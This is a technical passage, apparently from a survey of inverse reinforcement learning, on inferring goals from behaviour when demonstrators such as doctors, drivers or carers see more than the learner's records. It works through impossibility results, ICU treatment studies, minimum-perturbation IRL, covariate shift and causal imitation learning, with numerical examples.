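How far can this go? Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), argue that without assumptions about how people plan, behaviour says nothing about what they want. Call the process that turns a reward into a policy a planner $p$, so that $\pi=p(R)$. It includes the person's beliefs, habits and mistakes. The learner observes at most $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. These pairs all fit perfectly:

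- a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero;
- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what $\pi$ does;
- a planner that always picks the worst action, with the negative of that reward.

On the last account, the student went to look for the Mexican truck because she is trying to avoid everything she likes.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't rule out these seemingly contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, if simplicity means a short description. Any pair that fits can be used to compute $\pi$, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$. Each of the pairs above needs only a description of $\pi$ and a few fixed lines of instructions, so it is almost as short as the simplest pair possible. A true account of the student's beliefs, mistakes and tastes contains more detail than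 her behaviour alone, so it may well be longer.

This is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, because a machine that adopted the negative of the student's reward would work against her. More observation would not help, since $\pi$ already specifies what she would do in every situation.

Steinhardt and Evans raise a more practical version of the objection in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A learner with a wrong model of what people know or how they plan can predict their behaviour well and still be wrong about their values. The corner bonus of 4.2 and the taxi learner's preference for the back street are both examples.

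### Evidence from outside the behaviour

The impossibility argument places no restrictions on the planner. In practice, a learner often knows much about what a person could have seen, which rules out many planners. Baker and colleagues used the student's line of sight this way.

In *Exact Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control for Modeling Human Attention Switching*, Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2016) inferred the rewards of real drivers who repeatedly looked away from the motorway to use the car's infotainment system. In their model, the driver is rewarded for staying in the lane and using the screen, and penalized for each switch of attention. Looking at the road has no reward in itself. Drivers who look away still know the steering angle but have to guess the car's position, and they become less certain of it the longer they look away. Since the data show when drivers looked, the learner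 can calculate their belief from the estimated position and the time since the last look. It can then apply maximum causal entropy directly, without EM.

Schmitt and colleagues trained the model on recordings at one speed and tested it at others, using 1,452 five-second pieces of driving. The typical squared error in the car's position in the lane was 0.015 m² at both the training speed and the new speeds. A method that copied the drivers' policy directly had an error of 0.088 m² at the training speed and 0.097 m² at the new ones. The reward carried over to new conditions, which is good evidence that it captured something real. But it still depends on what the model assumes drivers can see. If drivers can follow the lane from the corner of their eye, they know more than the model assumes, and some of their long glances at the screen will be wrongly interpreted as indifference to staying in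 the lane.

Laboratory tasks give the researcher more control. In *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, a computer sets the target's position, so the researcher knows the true state while the subject sees it only with error. That leaves a few unknowns, including the subject's perceptual uncertainty, aversion to effort and any mistaken assumptions about how the target moves.

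Once the learner has restricted the planner, varying the situation becomes useful. The two students who both valued the look at 5.4 would behave differently if a truck worth 7 to each stood in the near spot. Looking would be worth 5.8 to the student who is 80% sure of a truck worth 7, so she would stay. It would be worth about 7.2 to the one hoping for a truck worth 24, so she would still go. This assumes that neither student's beliefs about the far spot change between the two days. Baker and colleagues also suggest adding a window in the wall that lets the student see the far spot without walking round. A student who wants information may go to the window if it is closer, while one who likes the corner will still go there.

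The learner could also ask, "How likely did you think it was?" The answer would separate the two students at once, provided that they answer honestly and remember what they thought before they looked. To use the answer, the learner has to connect ordinary sentences with probabilities. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that does this for observers watching a player solve a puzzle with locked doors and hidden keys. The model infers the player's goals, beliefs and plans together, then evaluates sentences about what the player believes. It matched people's judgments much better than a version that ignored the player's plans. Those people were judging someone else's beliefs, and a player's own reports might be less consistent with what the player does.

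All of these methods still need a prior that people are roughly rational, because a planner that always does the worst thing could also have normal eyesight and give misleading answers. Human observers seem to share this prior. Baker and colleagues think it may be accurate for simple tasks such as walking to food, but they warn that people could also apply it where others don't plan well. In five of their animations, the student took the longer way round to see the far spot, which no belief or desire in the model could justify. In 2011 these animations produced most of the model's largest errors in predicting people's ratings, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

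## Doctors who knew more than the hospital record

In the food-truck experiments, the learner could use the student's position to work out what she had seen. Hospital records rarely allow this. A doctor may have examined the patient, talked to the family or heard something from a nurse, but the database contains only certain measurements and the treatments.

Benac, Hüyük, Sharma and Doshi-Velez give a simple example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors know each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the database omits blood pressure.

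All the patients look the same to a learner with only the database, and 75% of them get B. Maximum-entropy IRL reproduces this share by setting $e^{r(B)-r(A)}=0.75/0.25=3$. It therefore infers that B's reward is higher by $\log 3\approx1.10$ and treats the choices of A as noise. Giving everyone B would mistreat the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, who need A. Choosing treatments at random with the fitted probabilities would be even worse. It would give B to three quarters of the patients who need A, and A to a quarter of those who need B, mistreating $0.25\times0.75+0.75\times0.25=37.5\%$ of all patients.

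Perhaps B is better for everyone and the doctors make mistakes a quarter of the time. Or perhaps a quarter of the patients need A and the doctors are always right. Under both explanations, each record of A has a probability of 0.25 and each record of B has a probability of 0.75. For 100 patients, both have a log-likelihood of $25\log0.25+75\log0.75\approx-56.2$, and their log-likelihoods would still be equal with more patients.

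Repeated treatment would help a little. If doctors treat each patient twice and the patient's blood pressure stays the same, doctors who are always right never switch treatments, whereas doctors who make mistakes independently would give 37.5% of patients one of each treatment. But a doctor who makes the same mistake twice with the same patient doesn't switch either.

Benac and colleagues say the choice between the explanations depends on whether we trust the data collection or the doctors more. They choose to trust the doctors.

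### Earlier studies of intensive care

Several groups have applied IRL to MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care stays at a hospital in Boston. The learner can't try treatments on patients, so it needs methods that work from past records alone. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) presents one such method.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. The model described each patient with 13 features and used a reward with seven weighted parts. The largest fitted weights were for the penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator (0.28) and for keeping vital signs within a normal range (0.26). On test patients, the resulting policy matched the doctors' combined choice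 of ventilation and sedation 53.9% of the time. A policy based on seven equal weights matched 53.5% of the time, so the doctors' choices barely distinguish between two quite different rewards.

Yu and colleagues first tried another IRL method, which failed to converge. They blamed features that reflect how long patients stayed and how often doctors put them on a ventilator. Both depend partly on patients' personal situations, shortages in the intensive-care wards and doctors' own preferences. Their final method converged, but it still had no data on these influences. If doctors take patients off ventilators sooner when beds are short, a learner that has no data on the shortage will infer that the doctors strongly prefer less ventilator time.

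In 2020, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez studied treatment for hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*. Doctors can give fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) or both. A flexible reward model matched 71% of the doctors' choices among 25 combinations of doses, and a simpler one that people could read matched 64%. An intensive-care doctor reviewed the simpler reward and agreed with most of the extremes, such as the penalties for low blood pressure and low urine output. He disagreed with some values in the middle, where the model sometimes gave more importance to creatinine, a measure of kidney function that these treatments hardly affect. The largest mismatches were at high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspected that doctors were responding to many other factors.

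Recording more variables doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared patients on 123 variables and still found 19 "decision regions", clusters of similar patients who often received different treatments. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, doctors were split between several options. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may not have seen a way to save these patients.

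Sometimes the learner discards information that the hospital did record. *Learning "What-if" Explanations* (2020) criticizes earlier methods for assuming that doctors act only on a patient's current measurements, when they also consider how those measurements have changed. A blood pressure of 65 that was 90 an hour ago may call for different treatment from one that has been 65 all day.

### Treating disagreement as error

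In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024), Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, again including Benac and Doshi-Velez, made the opposite assumption about doctors who depart from the norm. They used maximum-entropy IRL to fit a reward to the records of 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They then scored each patient's treatment by how much of this reward the doctors had given up, dropped the worst-scoring half of the patients and fitted the reward again.

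In the blood-pressure example, this procedure would drop every patient who received A. The second fit would use only patients who received B, so it would provide no reason ever to give A, even though the doctors had been right every time.

The real patients whom Bovenzi and colleagues dropped were about as likely to die in hospital as the others (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis). This doesn't support the idea that they received worse care, but it doesn't rule it out either, because patients differ in how sick they were to begin with and death is only one outcome. Bovenzi and colleagues also found that Black patients with hypotension would gain more than White patients from the consensus treatment (p = 0.026), which they interpret as a sign of unequal care. However, they measured the gain in learned reward, not health, and it could also appear if decisions about Black patients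 depended more on information missing from the records.

Inconsistent treatment may have other causes. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) assumes that a doctor's goal changes as the patient's condition develops, so it divides each case into stretches with different goals. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that when a doctor overrides an AI system's recommendation, the system should learn from the doctor's judgment.

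### How much would the doctors have to know?

Benac and colleagues ask for the smallest amount of missing information that would make the doctors' choices look nearly optimal. They don't try to recover the information itself. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, gives each patient $n$ a set of numbers $z_n$ that stands for whatever the record lacks, and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\ \sum_n\lVert z_n\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad-\sum_{n,t}\log\pi(a_{nt}\mid x_{nt},z_n)\le\zeta .$$

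Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded state of patient $n$ at time $t$, $a_{nt}$ is the treatment, and $\zeta$ sets how closely the model must match the doctors. When every $z_n$ is zero, this is ordinary IRL, which can match the doctors only to a limited degree. If $\zeta$ requires a closer match than that, some $z_n$ must be nonzero.

The size of $z_n$ means nothing unless the model fixes its scale. If the reward contained a term $\phi z_n$ with a free weight $\phi$, the learner could make $z_n$ as small as it liked by making $\phi$ large. Benac and colleagues therefore add $z_n$ to the reward directly:

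$$r(z_n,x,a)=\bar r_\theta(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)z_{n,k,a}.$$

All patients share the base reward $\bar r_\theta$. Each term in the sum is a bump of height one, centred on a point $\mu_k$ among the recorded states. The number $z_{n,k,a}$ raises or lowers the reward of treatment $a$ for patient $n$ when the recorded state is close to that point. For example, a patient might have a bonus for vasopressors when blood pressure is around 60 and no adjustment anywhere else.

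The method fits this model in two phases. In phase 1, it sets every $z_n$ to zero and learns the base reward by maximum causal entropy IRL. A neural network estimates the action values $Q$. The method has no model of how patients respond to treatment, so it uses the recorded next states to keep these values roughly consistent with the soft Bellman recursion.

In phase 2, it freezes the base reward and minimizes

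$$-\sum_{n,t}\log\pi(a_{nt}\mid x_{nt},z_n)+\lambda B+\alpha\sum_n\Big(\lVert z_n\rVert_1+\sum_k\lVert z_{n,k}\rVert_2\Big)+\beta D .$$

The first term rewards matching the doctors, and $B$ measures violations of the Bellman recursion. The penalty with weight $\alpha$ keeps the adjustments small and switches off bumps that a patient doesn't need. It applies once per patient, however many decisions the adjustments affect. The last term keeps the action values at $z=0$ close to their phase 1 values, with $D$ measuring how far they have moved. Without this term, the network could improve its match for everyone by changing these values, and $z$ would understate how much the base reward had failed to explain.

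### The blood-pressure example again

In phase 1, B is estimated to be better by 1.10. For phase 2, suppose there is a single bump, one decision per patient and a simplified penalty of 0.05 per unit of $z$. Increasing $z$ is worthwhile while each unit adds more than 0.05 to the log-probability of the recorded treatment, which holds until that probability reaches 95%. This requires an advantage of $\log19\approx2.94$ for the recorded treatment. Patients who received A therefore need an adjustment of $2.94+1.10=4.04$, and those who received B need $2.94-1.10\approx1.85$, using unrounded values. The average across patients is about 2.4.

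If doctors instead make 20 such decisions for each patient and blood pressure stays the same throughout, the penalty still applies only once, so the adjustment grows until the probability reaches 99.75%. The average size rises to 5.4, even though the record still lacks only one fact per patient. Sizes of $z$ are therefore comparable only between analyses of the same decisions with the same settings. They also depend on the scale of the noise. With the value of 0.3 that Benac and colleagues used, reaching 95% in the one-decision case would require an average size of only 0.72.

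### Navigation, cancer and intensive care

Benac and colleagues began with simulations in which they controlled what was hidden. In the navigation tasks, an agent moves up to the centre of a square and then turns left or right, depending on a bit that the learner can't see. In two longer tasks, the agent jumps to the top of the square after its first choice and chooses left or right again. In one, the same bit decides both choices, and in the other, each choice has its own bit.

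In the cancer simulator, an expert decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy for a slow-growing brain tumour. The learner receives only some of the expert's information. The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays by patients with hypotension and about 100,000 hourly decisions to give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither.

| Task | What the learner sees | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with $z$ | Average size of $z$ |
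|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position; one bit hidden | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked choices | Position; one bit hidden | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate choices | Position; two bits hidden | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one type of tumour tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Month and two types of tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
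| Cancer | Month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |

The navigation accuracies are for the places where the agent has to choose. Everywhere else, ordinary IRL was already almost perfect.

In each domain, $z$ was larger when the learner had less of the relevant information. Adding weakly predictive variables to the intensive-care data hardly changed $z$. This is a good sign, because a measure that only counted missing columns would have fallen. The method also identified where information was missing. When the cancer learner saw only the month, ordinary IRL did worst around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method made its largest adjustments near those months.

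The close match between $z$ and the number of hidden bits may be partly due to the design of the navigation tasks. When one bit decided both choices, the agent always went left twice or right twice, so a single broad bonus for going left could have covered both choices. It would be useful to test an agent that goes left and then right, which would need two different bonuses even if one bit decided both choices. Each experiment used only one set of demonstrations, so it is unclear how much the sizes would vary between samples.

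### What a large $z$ could mean

If the doctors in the blood-pressure example had given A by mistake, the database would be the same, and so would the average of 2.4. The method assumes the doctors are nearly optimal and counts everything the base reward can't explain as missing information. The simulated demonstrators were all experts, so the experiments don't show how much real mistakes would add. In the intensive-care data, the remaining 5.6 could come from bedside observations, mistakes, differences in style between doctors, or a base reward that fits poorly.

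High accuracy is not evidence that the doctors had good reasons either, because with enough freedom $z_n$ can encode the whole sequence of treatments and fit any behaviour. The intensive-care model had 30 bumps and four actions, which gives 120 adjustable numbers for each stay, while an average stay had about 59 decisions. The penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but the model still matched the doctors slightly better when given only the time than when given every variable. Benac and colleagues compare their 90% with 50–60% for the strongest earlier methods on the same task. These figures are not directly comparable, because their method needs a patient's treatments before it can choose that patient's $z$. It could not predict a new patient's treatments this well.

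Representing missing information as a change in reward also makes it hard to tell what a doctor knew from what she preferred. One doctor may give vasopressors because of something she saw at the bedside, while another prefers them in general, and the inferred reward would include the same bonus for vasopressors in both cases. Comparing doctors might help separate the two explanations. A bonus that appears across one doctor's patients is more likely to reflect a preference, unless that doctor specializes in patients who need vasopressors.

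The method doesn't correct the base reward. Suppose that A is better than B by 10 for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, whose lives are at risk, and that B is better by 1 for the others. Averaged over all patients, A is better by $0.25\times10-0.75\times1=1.75$. Phase 1 still estimates that B is better by 1.10, because it uses only how often doctors chose each treatment, and phase 2 leaves that reward unchanged. A large $z$ suggests that something may be missing from the record, but it doesn't show what the doctors' goals would look like with a complete record.

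### How statisticians measure the same worry

Statisticians who estimate the effect of a treatment have a similar problem, because an unrecorded factor may influence both who gets the treatment and how well they do. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn the result. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, describe a summary called the robustness value. For a regression estimate with t-statistic $t$ and $d$ degrees of freedom, it is

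$$RV=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\Big),\qquad f=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt d}.$$

With $t=4$ and $d=400$, $f$ is 0.2 and the robustness value is 18%. A hidden factor that explained 18% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome would reduce the estimated effect to zero, but one that explained less than 18% of both could not.

The robustness value measures how much hidden influence a conclusion could withstand, so a high value is reassuring. A large $z$ is a reason for caution because it means that an assumption about the doctors requires a lot of hidden information. $z$ also lacks the robustness value's natural scale of 0 to 100%.

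Both are easier to interpret when compared with recorded variables. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) describes treating a recorded variable as if it were missing, measuring its strength and comparing this with the robustness value. Benac and colleagues did something similar by hiding columns. In the intensive-care data, adding the more informative variables reduced $z$ from 13.6 to 5.6. Very roughly, to account for the remaining 5.6, the doctors would have to have used further information worth about 70% of what those variables supplied. Whether doctors could plausibly have had that much is a medical question. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of such expert knowledge in sensitivity analysis as an open problem.

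### Telling knowledge from mistakes

What happened to patients after treatment may help show whether their doctors knew more than the record or made mistakes. The treatments alone can't settle this. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023) studied how doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where doctors' decisions departed from its predictions. They then used the patients' later health to judge whether the doctors had known better, and found that often they had not. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who did not benefit, but left some high-risk patients untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say a natural experiment, based on differences in testing rates between shifts, confirmed these findings.

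In the blood-pressure example, comparing patients who received A with those who received B could mislead, because patients with low blood pressure may be sicker to begin with. Comparing shifts would be fairer. If chance determines which patients each shift sees, and patients recover less well on a shift that gives A more often, that would suggest that the extra uses of A were mistakes.

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out what a researcher has to assume to detect a decision maker's mistakes. If every recorded characteristic might affect the decision maker's goals, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, some combination of goals and private information can justify any pattern of choices. The researcher can test for mistakes if some characteristics affect only the decision maker's predictions and there are known limits on the missing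 outcomes.

Rambachan applied this to judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial based on whether they are likely to return to court. Nobody knows how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear, but the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, which puts an upper limit on the number. Suppose that a defendant's race may affect the judge's goals, but the defendant's record affects only the judge's predictions. Among defendants of the same race, the judge should not release a group that fails to appear at a higher rate than the upper limit for a group she detains. At least 20% of the judges broke this rule, and under these assumptions no private information could justify their choices.

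Minimum-perturbation IRL uses neither outcomes nor a restriction of this kind, so it can't detect such mistakes. Outcomes have limits too, because the record never shows what would have happened under the other treatment. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that when decisions are sequential, a test based on choices and the outcomes that followed can't identify which of two decision makers is better informed. Asking them to forecast the results of their actions can make this possible. A doctor who gives A could write down the blood pressure she expects the patient to have an hour later, and a researcher could check whether her forecasts are more accurate than ones based on the record alone.

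## Carers copied by a robot that sees less

The hospital studies mostly tried to explain what doctors had done, but a robot that learns to dress people by copying a carer also has to do the job itself. The carer may know that a patient has a stiff shoulder or dislikes firm pressure, and the recordings may leave this out. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in simulation, where each carer was a policy trained with full knowledge of the patients.

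In their model, each episode has a randomly drawn context $z$, such as the patient's build and impairment, that stays fixed throughout. The demonstrator's policy $\pi(a\mid s,z)$ uses the context, but the recordings contain only states and actions. The robot sees $z$ when it acts, so only the recordings are incomplete. It can practise, but in the pure imitation problem it receives no reward.

The robot imitates by matching how often each action occurs in each state. If $\rho(z)$ is the mix of contexts, this frequency is

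$$d_\rho^\pi(s,a)=\sum_z\rho(z)\,d^\pi(s,a\mid z),$$

where $d^\pi(s,a\mid z)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on $(s,a)$ in context $z$. This amounts to feature matching with one feature for every pair of state and action.

Suppose a patient's weaker arm should go into its sleeve first, and half the patients have a weaker left arm. The carer always gets this right, so half the recordings start with the left arm. A robot that always starts with the *stronger* arm would produce the same frequencies. Tennenholtz and colleagues give an equivalent example and point out that the robot can't rule out the wrong policy from the data, because that policy would be best if the reward were reversed. They prove that, when the demonstrator and robot face the same mix of contexts, every deterministic policy with the demonstrator's frequencies is best under some reward. The robot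 can hedge by picking one of these policies at random for each episode, which here would mean starting with the correct arm half the time.

Unequal numbers of patients with weaker left and right arms help distinguish the correct policy from the reversed one in the recordings. If 70% of patients in both groups have a weaker left arm, the correct policy starts on the left 70% of the time and the reversed policy does so 30% of the time.

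### When the robot's patients are different

Suppose that 70% of the carer's patients had a weaker left arm, but only 30% of the robot's patients do. The reversed policy starts on the left for 70% of the robot's patients, the same share as in the recordings, while the correct policy does so for 30%. A robot that matches the recorded frequency will therefore choose the wrong arm for every patient.

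Statisticians call such a change in the mix a covariate shift. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that imitation can fail this badly whenever the context has no effect on how states change and there are at least as many contexts as actions. In that case, a learner that knows neither the reward nor the mix in the recordings can't distinguish between two policies, each of which is best under one possible reward and worst under another. Contexts that do affect how states change are easier to handle because they leave traces in the recordings. If a weak arm moved slowly into its sleeve, the recordings would show which arm was weak.

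A known limit on the size of the shift can also help. Suppose the recorded carers start on the left 70% of the time, 60% of the robot's patients have a weaker left arm, and the odds of a weaker left arm differ by at most a factor of 2 between the recorded patients and the robot's patients. If carers start with the weaker arm, the odds differ by a factor of $(0.7/0.3)/(0.6/0.4)\approx1.6$. If they start with the stronger arm, the factor is 3.5, which exceeds the limit, so the learner can reject that explanation.

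According to another theorem in the paper, if the reward does not depend on the context, every policy that matches the demonstrator's frequencies is optimal, even after a shift, provided that the recordings include every kind of patient the robot will meet. This seems to need a further assumption. Suppose the reward simply counts finished sleeves, and half of the carer's patients were too stiff to finish in time, but only a fifth of the robot's patients are. The robot could finish with 80% of its patients, but it can match the recordings and get the same reward as the carer by giving up on some flexible patients and finishing with only half. The theorem holds if the best achievable reward is the same for both groups of patients. The equivalent condition was probably close to true in the experiment that supports the theorem, in which an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and only the layout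 of the walls shifted.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested imitation without a reward in a simulated recommender system. The learner had 100 expert trajectories that left out 20 features of each user. It reached the optimal score when the mix of users in the recordings matched the mix it served. Its score fell as the two mixes diverged, and when they were mirror images, it learned a catastrophic policy even though its training objective indicated success.

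The dressing experiment was different because the robot also received a reward for succeeding. Dressing was one of four simulated tasks, along with feeding, bathing and giving a drink. The contexts included the patient's size, whether they had a tremor, weakness or limited movement, and the speed and pressure they preferred. A strong shift hurt performance in dressing, feeding and drinking, but robots that used the recordings still learned better policies in all four tasks than robots that had only the reward.

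Tennenholtz and colleagues reduced the harm from the shift by reweighting whole recordings. Each recording involves one patient, so weighting some more heavily changes the mix of patients. Their algorithm tries random sets of weights and keeps the set that brings the recordings closest to the robot's current behaviour. They prove that an idealized version converges to an optimal policy, but not that the recordings speed up learning. The proof also requires the reward signal. Without that signal, reweighting would make the problem worse, because the robot could make the recordings match either choice of arm.

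### A prize behind one of two doors

So far, the robot has known everything about the patient by the time it acts. If it doesn't, even a correct reward may not be enough for it to match the demonstrator. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The demonstrator can see where it is and always gets it. The learner can't, so any policy it follows gets the prize half the time. No policy can therefore raise the learner's average for the feature "prize" from 0.5 to the demonstrator's 1.

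Maximum-entropy IRL then has no solution. In its usual form, it looks for the weight $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\max_\pi\big[H(\pi)+\theta\,(f_\pi-\tilde f)\big],$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy of the learner's policy, $f_\pi$ is its average number of prizes and $\tilde f$ is the demonstrator's. Whatever $\theta$ is, the learner's best policy is to choose at random, which gives an entropy of $\log2$ and 0.5 prizes. The expression becomes $\log2-0.5\,\theta$, which keeps falling as $\theta$ rises. Each update increases the weight on the prize and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the final weight depends only on when the learner stops.

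Now suppose the learner can listen at a door before choosing. Listening reduces its reward by $c$ and reveals the right door 85% of the time. The learner's average reward would then be $0.85-c$, so it should listen if $c$ is below 0.35. But the demonstrator can already see the prize, so it never listens for any positive $c$. The data therefore contain no evidence about whether listening is worthwhile for the learner.

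Feature matching makes this worse. The demonstrator's average number of listens is zero, so the fitted weight on listening falls without limit. The learner mistakes the demonstrator's lack of need to listen for a dislike of listening, much as a learner watching the student and the food trucks could mistake her need to look for a liking for the corner. In the same way, a robot that copies a carer who already knows which shoulder is sore will not learn to ask which one hurts.

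### Planning with the learner's own view

A learner can at least use a policy that depends only on its own observations. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe et al., 2021) developed a maximum-causal-entropy method for learning such policies in POMDPs. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis et al., 2023) extended the method to more flexible rewards and tested it on a simulated ground robot.

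The method works with visit counts instead of policies. Let $n(s)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$, and $n(s,a)$ the number of times the learner takes action $a$ there. The causal entropy is

$$-\sum_{s,a}n(s,a)\log\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)},$$

which is concave in the counts. The expected reward is linear in them, and so is the requirement that visits to each state add up correctly from one step to the next. If the learner could see the state, finding the best policy for a given reward would be a convex problem.

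The difficulty comes from the requirement that the learner act only on its observations $o$:

$$n(s,a)=n(s)\sum_o O(o\mid s)\,\pi(a\mid o).$$

Here $O(o\mid s)$ is the probability of seeing $o$ in state $s$. The right-hand side multiplies two unknowns, $n(s)$ and $\pi$. Suppose two corridors look the same. A robot that always turns left visits the first corridor once and the second three times, and a robot that never turns left visits the first three times and the second once. Averaging their counts gives two visits to each corridor, with left turns on 25% of visits to the first and 75% of visits to the second. No single policy can produce these counts, because the robot can't tell the corridors apart. The set of allowed counts is therefore not convex.

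Djeumou and colleagues solve a series of easier problems instead. They start from some policy, replace the product with a linear approximation that is accurate nearby, and solve the resulting linear program while limiting how far each probability can move. They then calculate the new policy's true visit counts. If the new policy is better than the old one, they keep it and allow larger moves. Otherwise they return to the old one and allow only smaller moves. Once this reaches a local optimum for the current reward, they adjust the weights and repeat.

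They note that exact feature matching may be infeasible when the expert sees more than the learner, so they use the min-max form given above instead of a strict constraint. This does not always help, as the two-door problem shows. They also give the learner rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid the traps" or "stay off the gravel until you reach the goal", and require it to obey them with at least a given probability. Such rules can supply information missing from the demonstrations. For example, "Do not open a door until you have listened" would solve the two-door problem, if the designer already knew that listening was worthwhile.

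### Mazes, guards and gravel

In one experiment, an agent had to leave a 14-cell maze quickly while avoiding two traps. The learner could see only the walls next to it, and several cells looked alike. An expert that knew its position earned 48.22 on average, and one with the learner's limited view earned 47.83. Although the experts were almost equally good, a learner with no memory and no safety rule earned 57% less when it copied the expert that knew its position than when it copied the other. With ten memory states, the loss was 18%. With a rule requiring at least a 90% chance of avoiding the traps, there was almost no loss.

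Some of the difficulty would remain even if the learner knew the true reward. When the method planned with the true reward in the maze, it earned 39.24 with no memory and 46.32 with ten memory states.

In a harder game, the agent had to reach an exit without being detected by two guards whose routes it didn't know. The method failed to learn the task without a rule, but learned an optimal policy when given one that required the agent to reach the exit undetected with a probability above 98%. However, this rule states most of the task, just as the rule about traps states part of the maze's reward. These results are better evidence that telling the learner what to do helps than that the learner became better at inferring it from the expert.

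A person steered the ground robot through a simulated village ten times, mostly along roads but sometimes across gravel. The learner could see four grid cells in each direction and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. With a rule against driving on gravel before the goal, it reached a target and kept off the gravel, while a learner without the rule did not. The rule helped here partly because it corrected flaws in the demonstrations, which more demonstrations of the same kind might not have done.

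The method also handles much larger problems than earlier IRL methods for POMDPs, which typically managed tens of states. Within a one-hour limit, it found a policy for a pursuit game with 36,361 states, while the other solvers found none. On small problems, a standard solver was often faster and slightly better. The method requires advance knowledge of how the state changes and what the learner will see in each state.

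### When copying is still safe

Missing information doesn't always matter. A carer dressing a patient might start with the left arm because the wardrobe is on that side. If the order makes no difference to the patient, a robot that can't see the wardrobe can start with either arm. But if the carer started on the left because the patient has a sore shoulder, the robot has to start there too.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) turned this distinction into a general test. It represents the situation as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The learner needs a set of variables it can see such that, given their values, the demonstrator's action provides no information about the reward except through the action's own effects. If such a set exists, the learner can earn the demonstrator's average reward by copying how the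 action depends on those variables, without ever knowing what the reward is. If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success.

The main example is a driver who watches the tail light of the car in front. Drones record the positions and speeds of the cars but not the light. In a simple version, the right choice depends on both the traffic and the light, and someone who knows only the traffic has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. The driver always chooses correctly and earns 1. A copy that perfectly reproduces the recorded frequencies earns 0.5 on average. If the light affected the driver but not which choice was best, the same copy would earn as much as the driver.

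The test covers every model that fits the diagram, so when it fails, imitation may still be possible with a particular dataset. Zhang and colleagues give a method for finding some of these cases. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to several decisions in a row. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) considers influences that disappear in some situations. For example, the tail light might have no influence when the car in front is far away.

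*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) reports that Ruan and colleagues extended these conditions to IRL in 2023. In 2024 they developed robust methods for cases where exact imitation is impossible without further assumptions. With an IRL version, a robot can try to improve on the demonstrator's frequencies instead of only reproducing them. But it still has to know the causal diagram, which the recordings don't provide.

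### Influences that the expert doesn't see either

Shao and colleagues separate hidden influences that the expert sees from those that nobody sees. In their example, an airline's pricing expert knows about holidays and events that the data omit. Fuel and other operating costs also move the final price, but the expert doesn't know them when setting the profit margin. The recorded action is

$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t)+\varepsilon_t,$$

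where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u_t$ is what only the expert sees, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise that the expert doesn't see.

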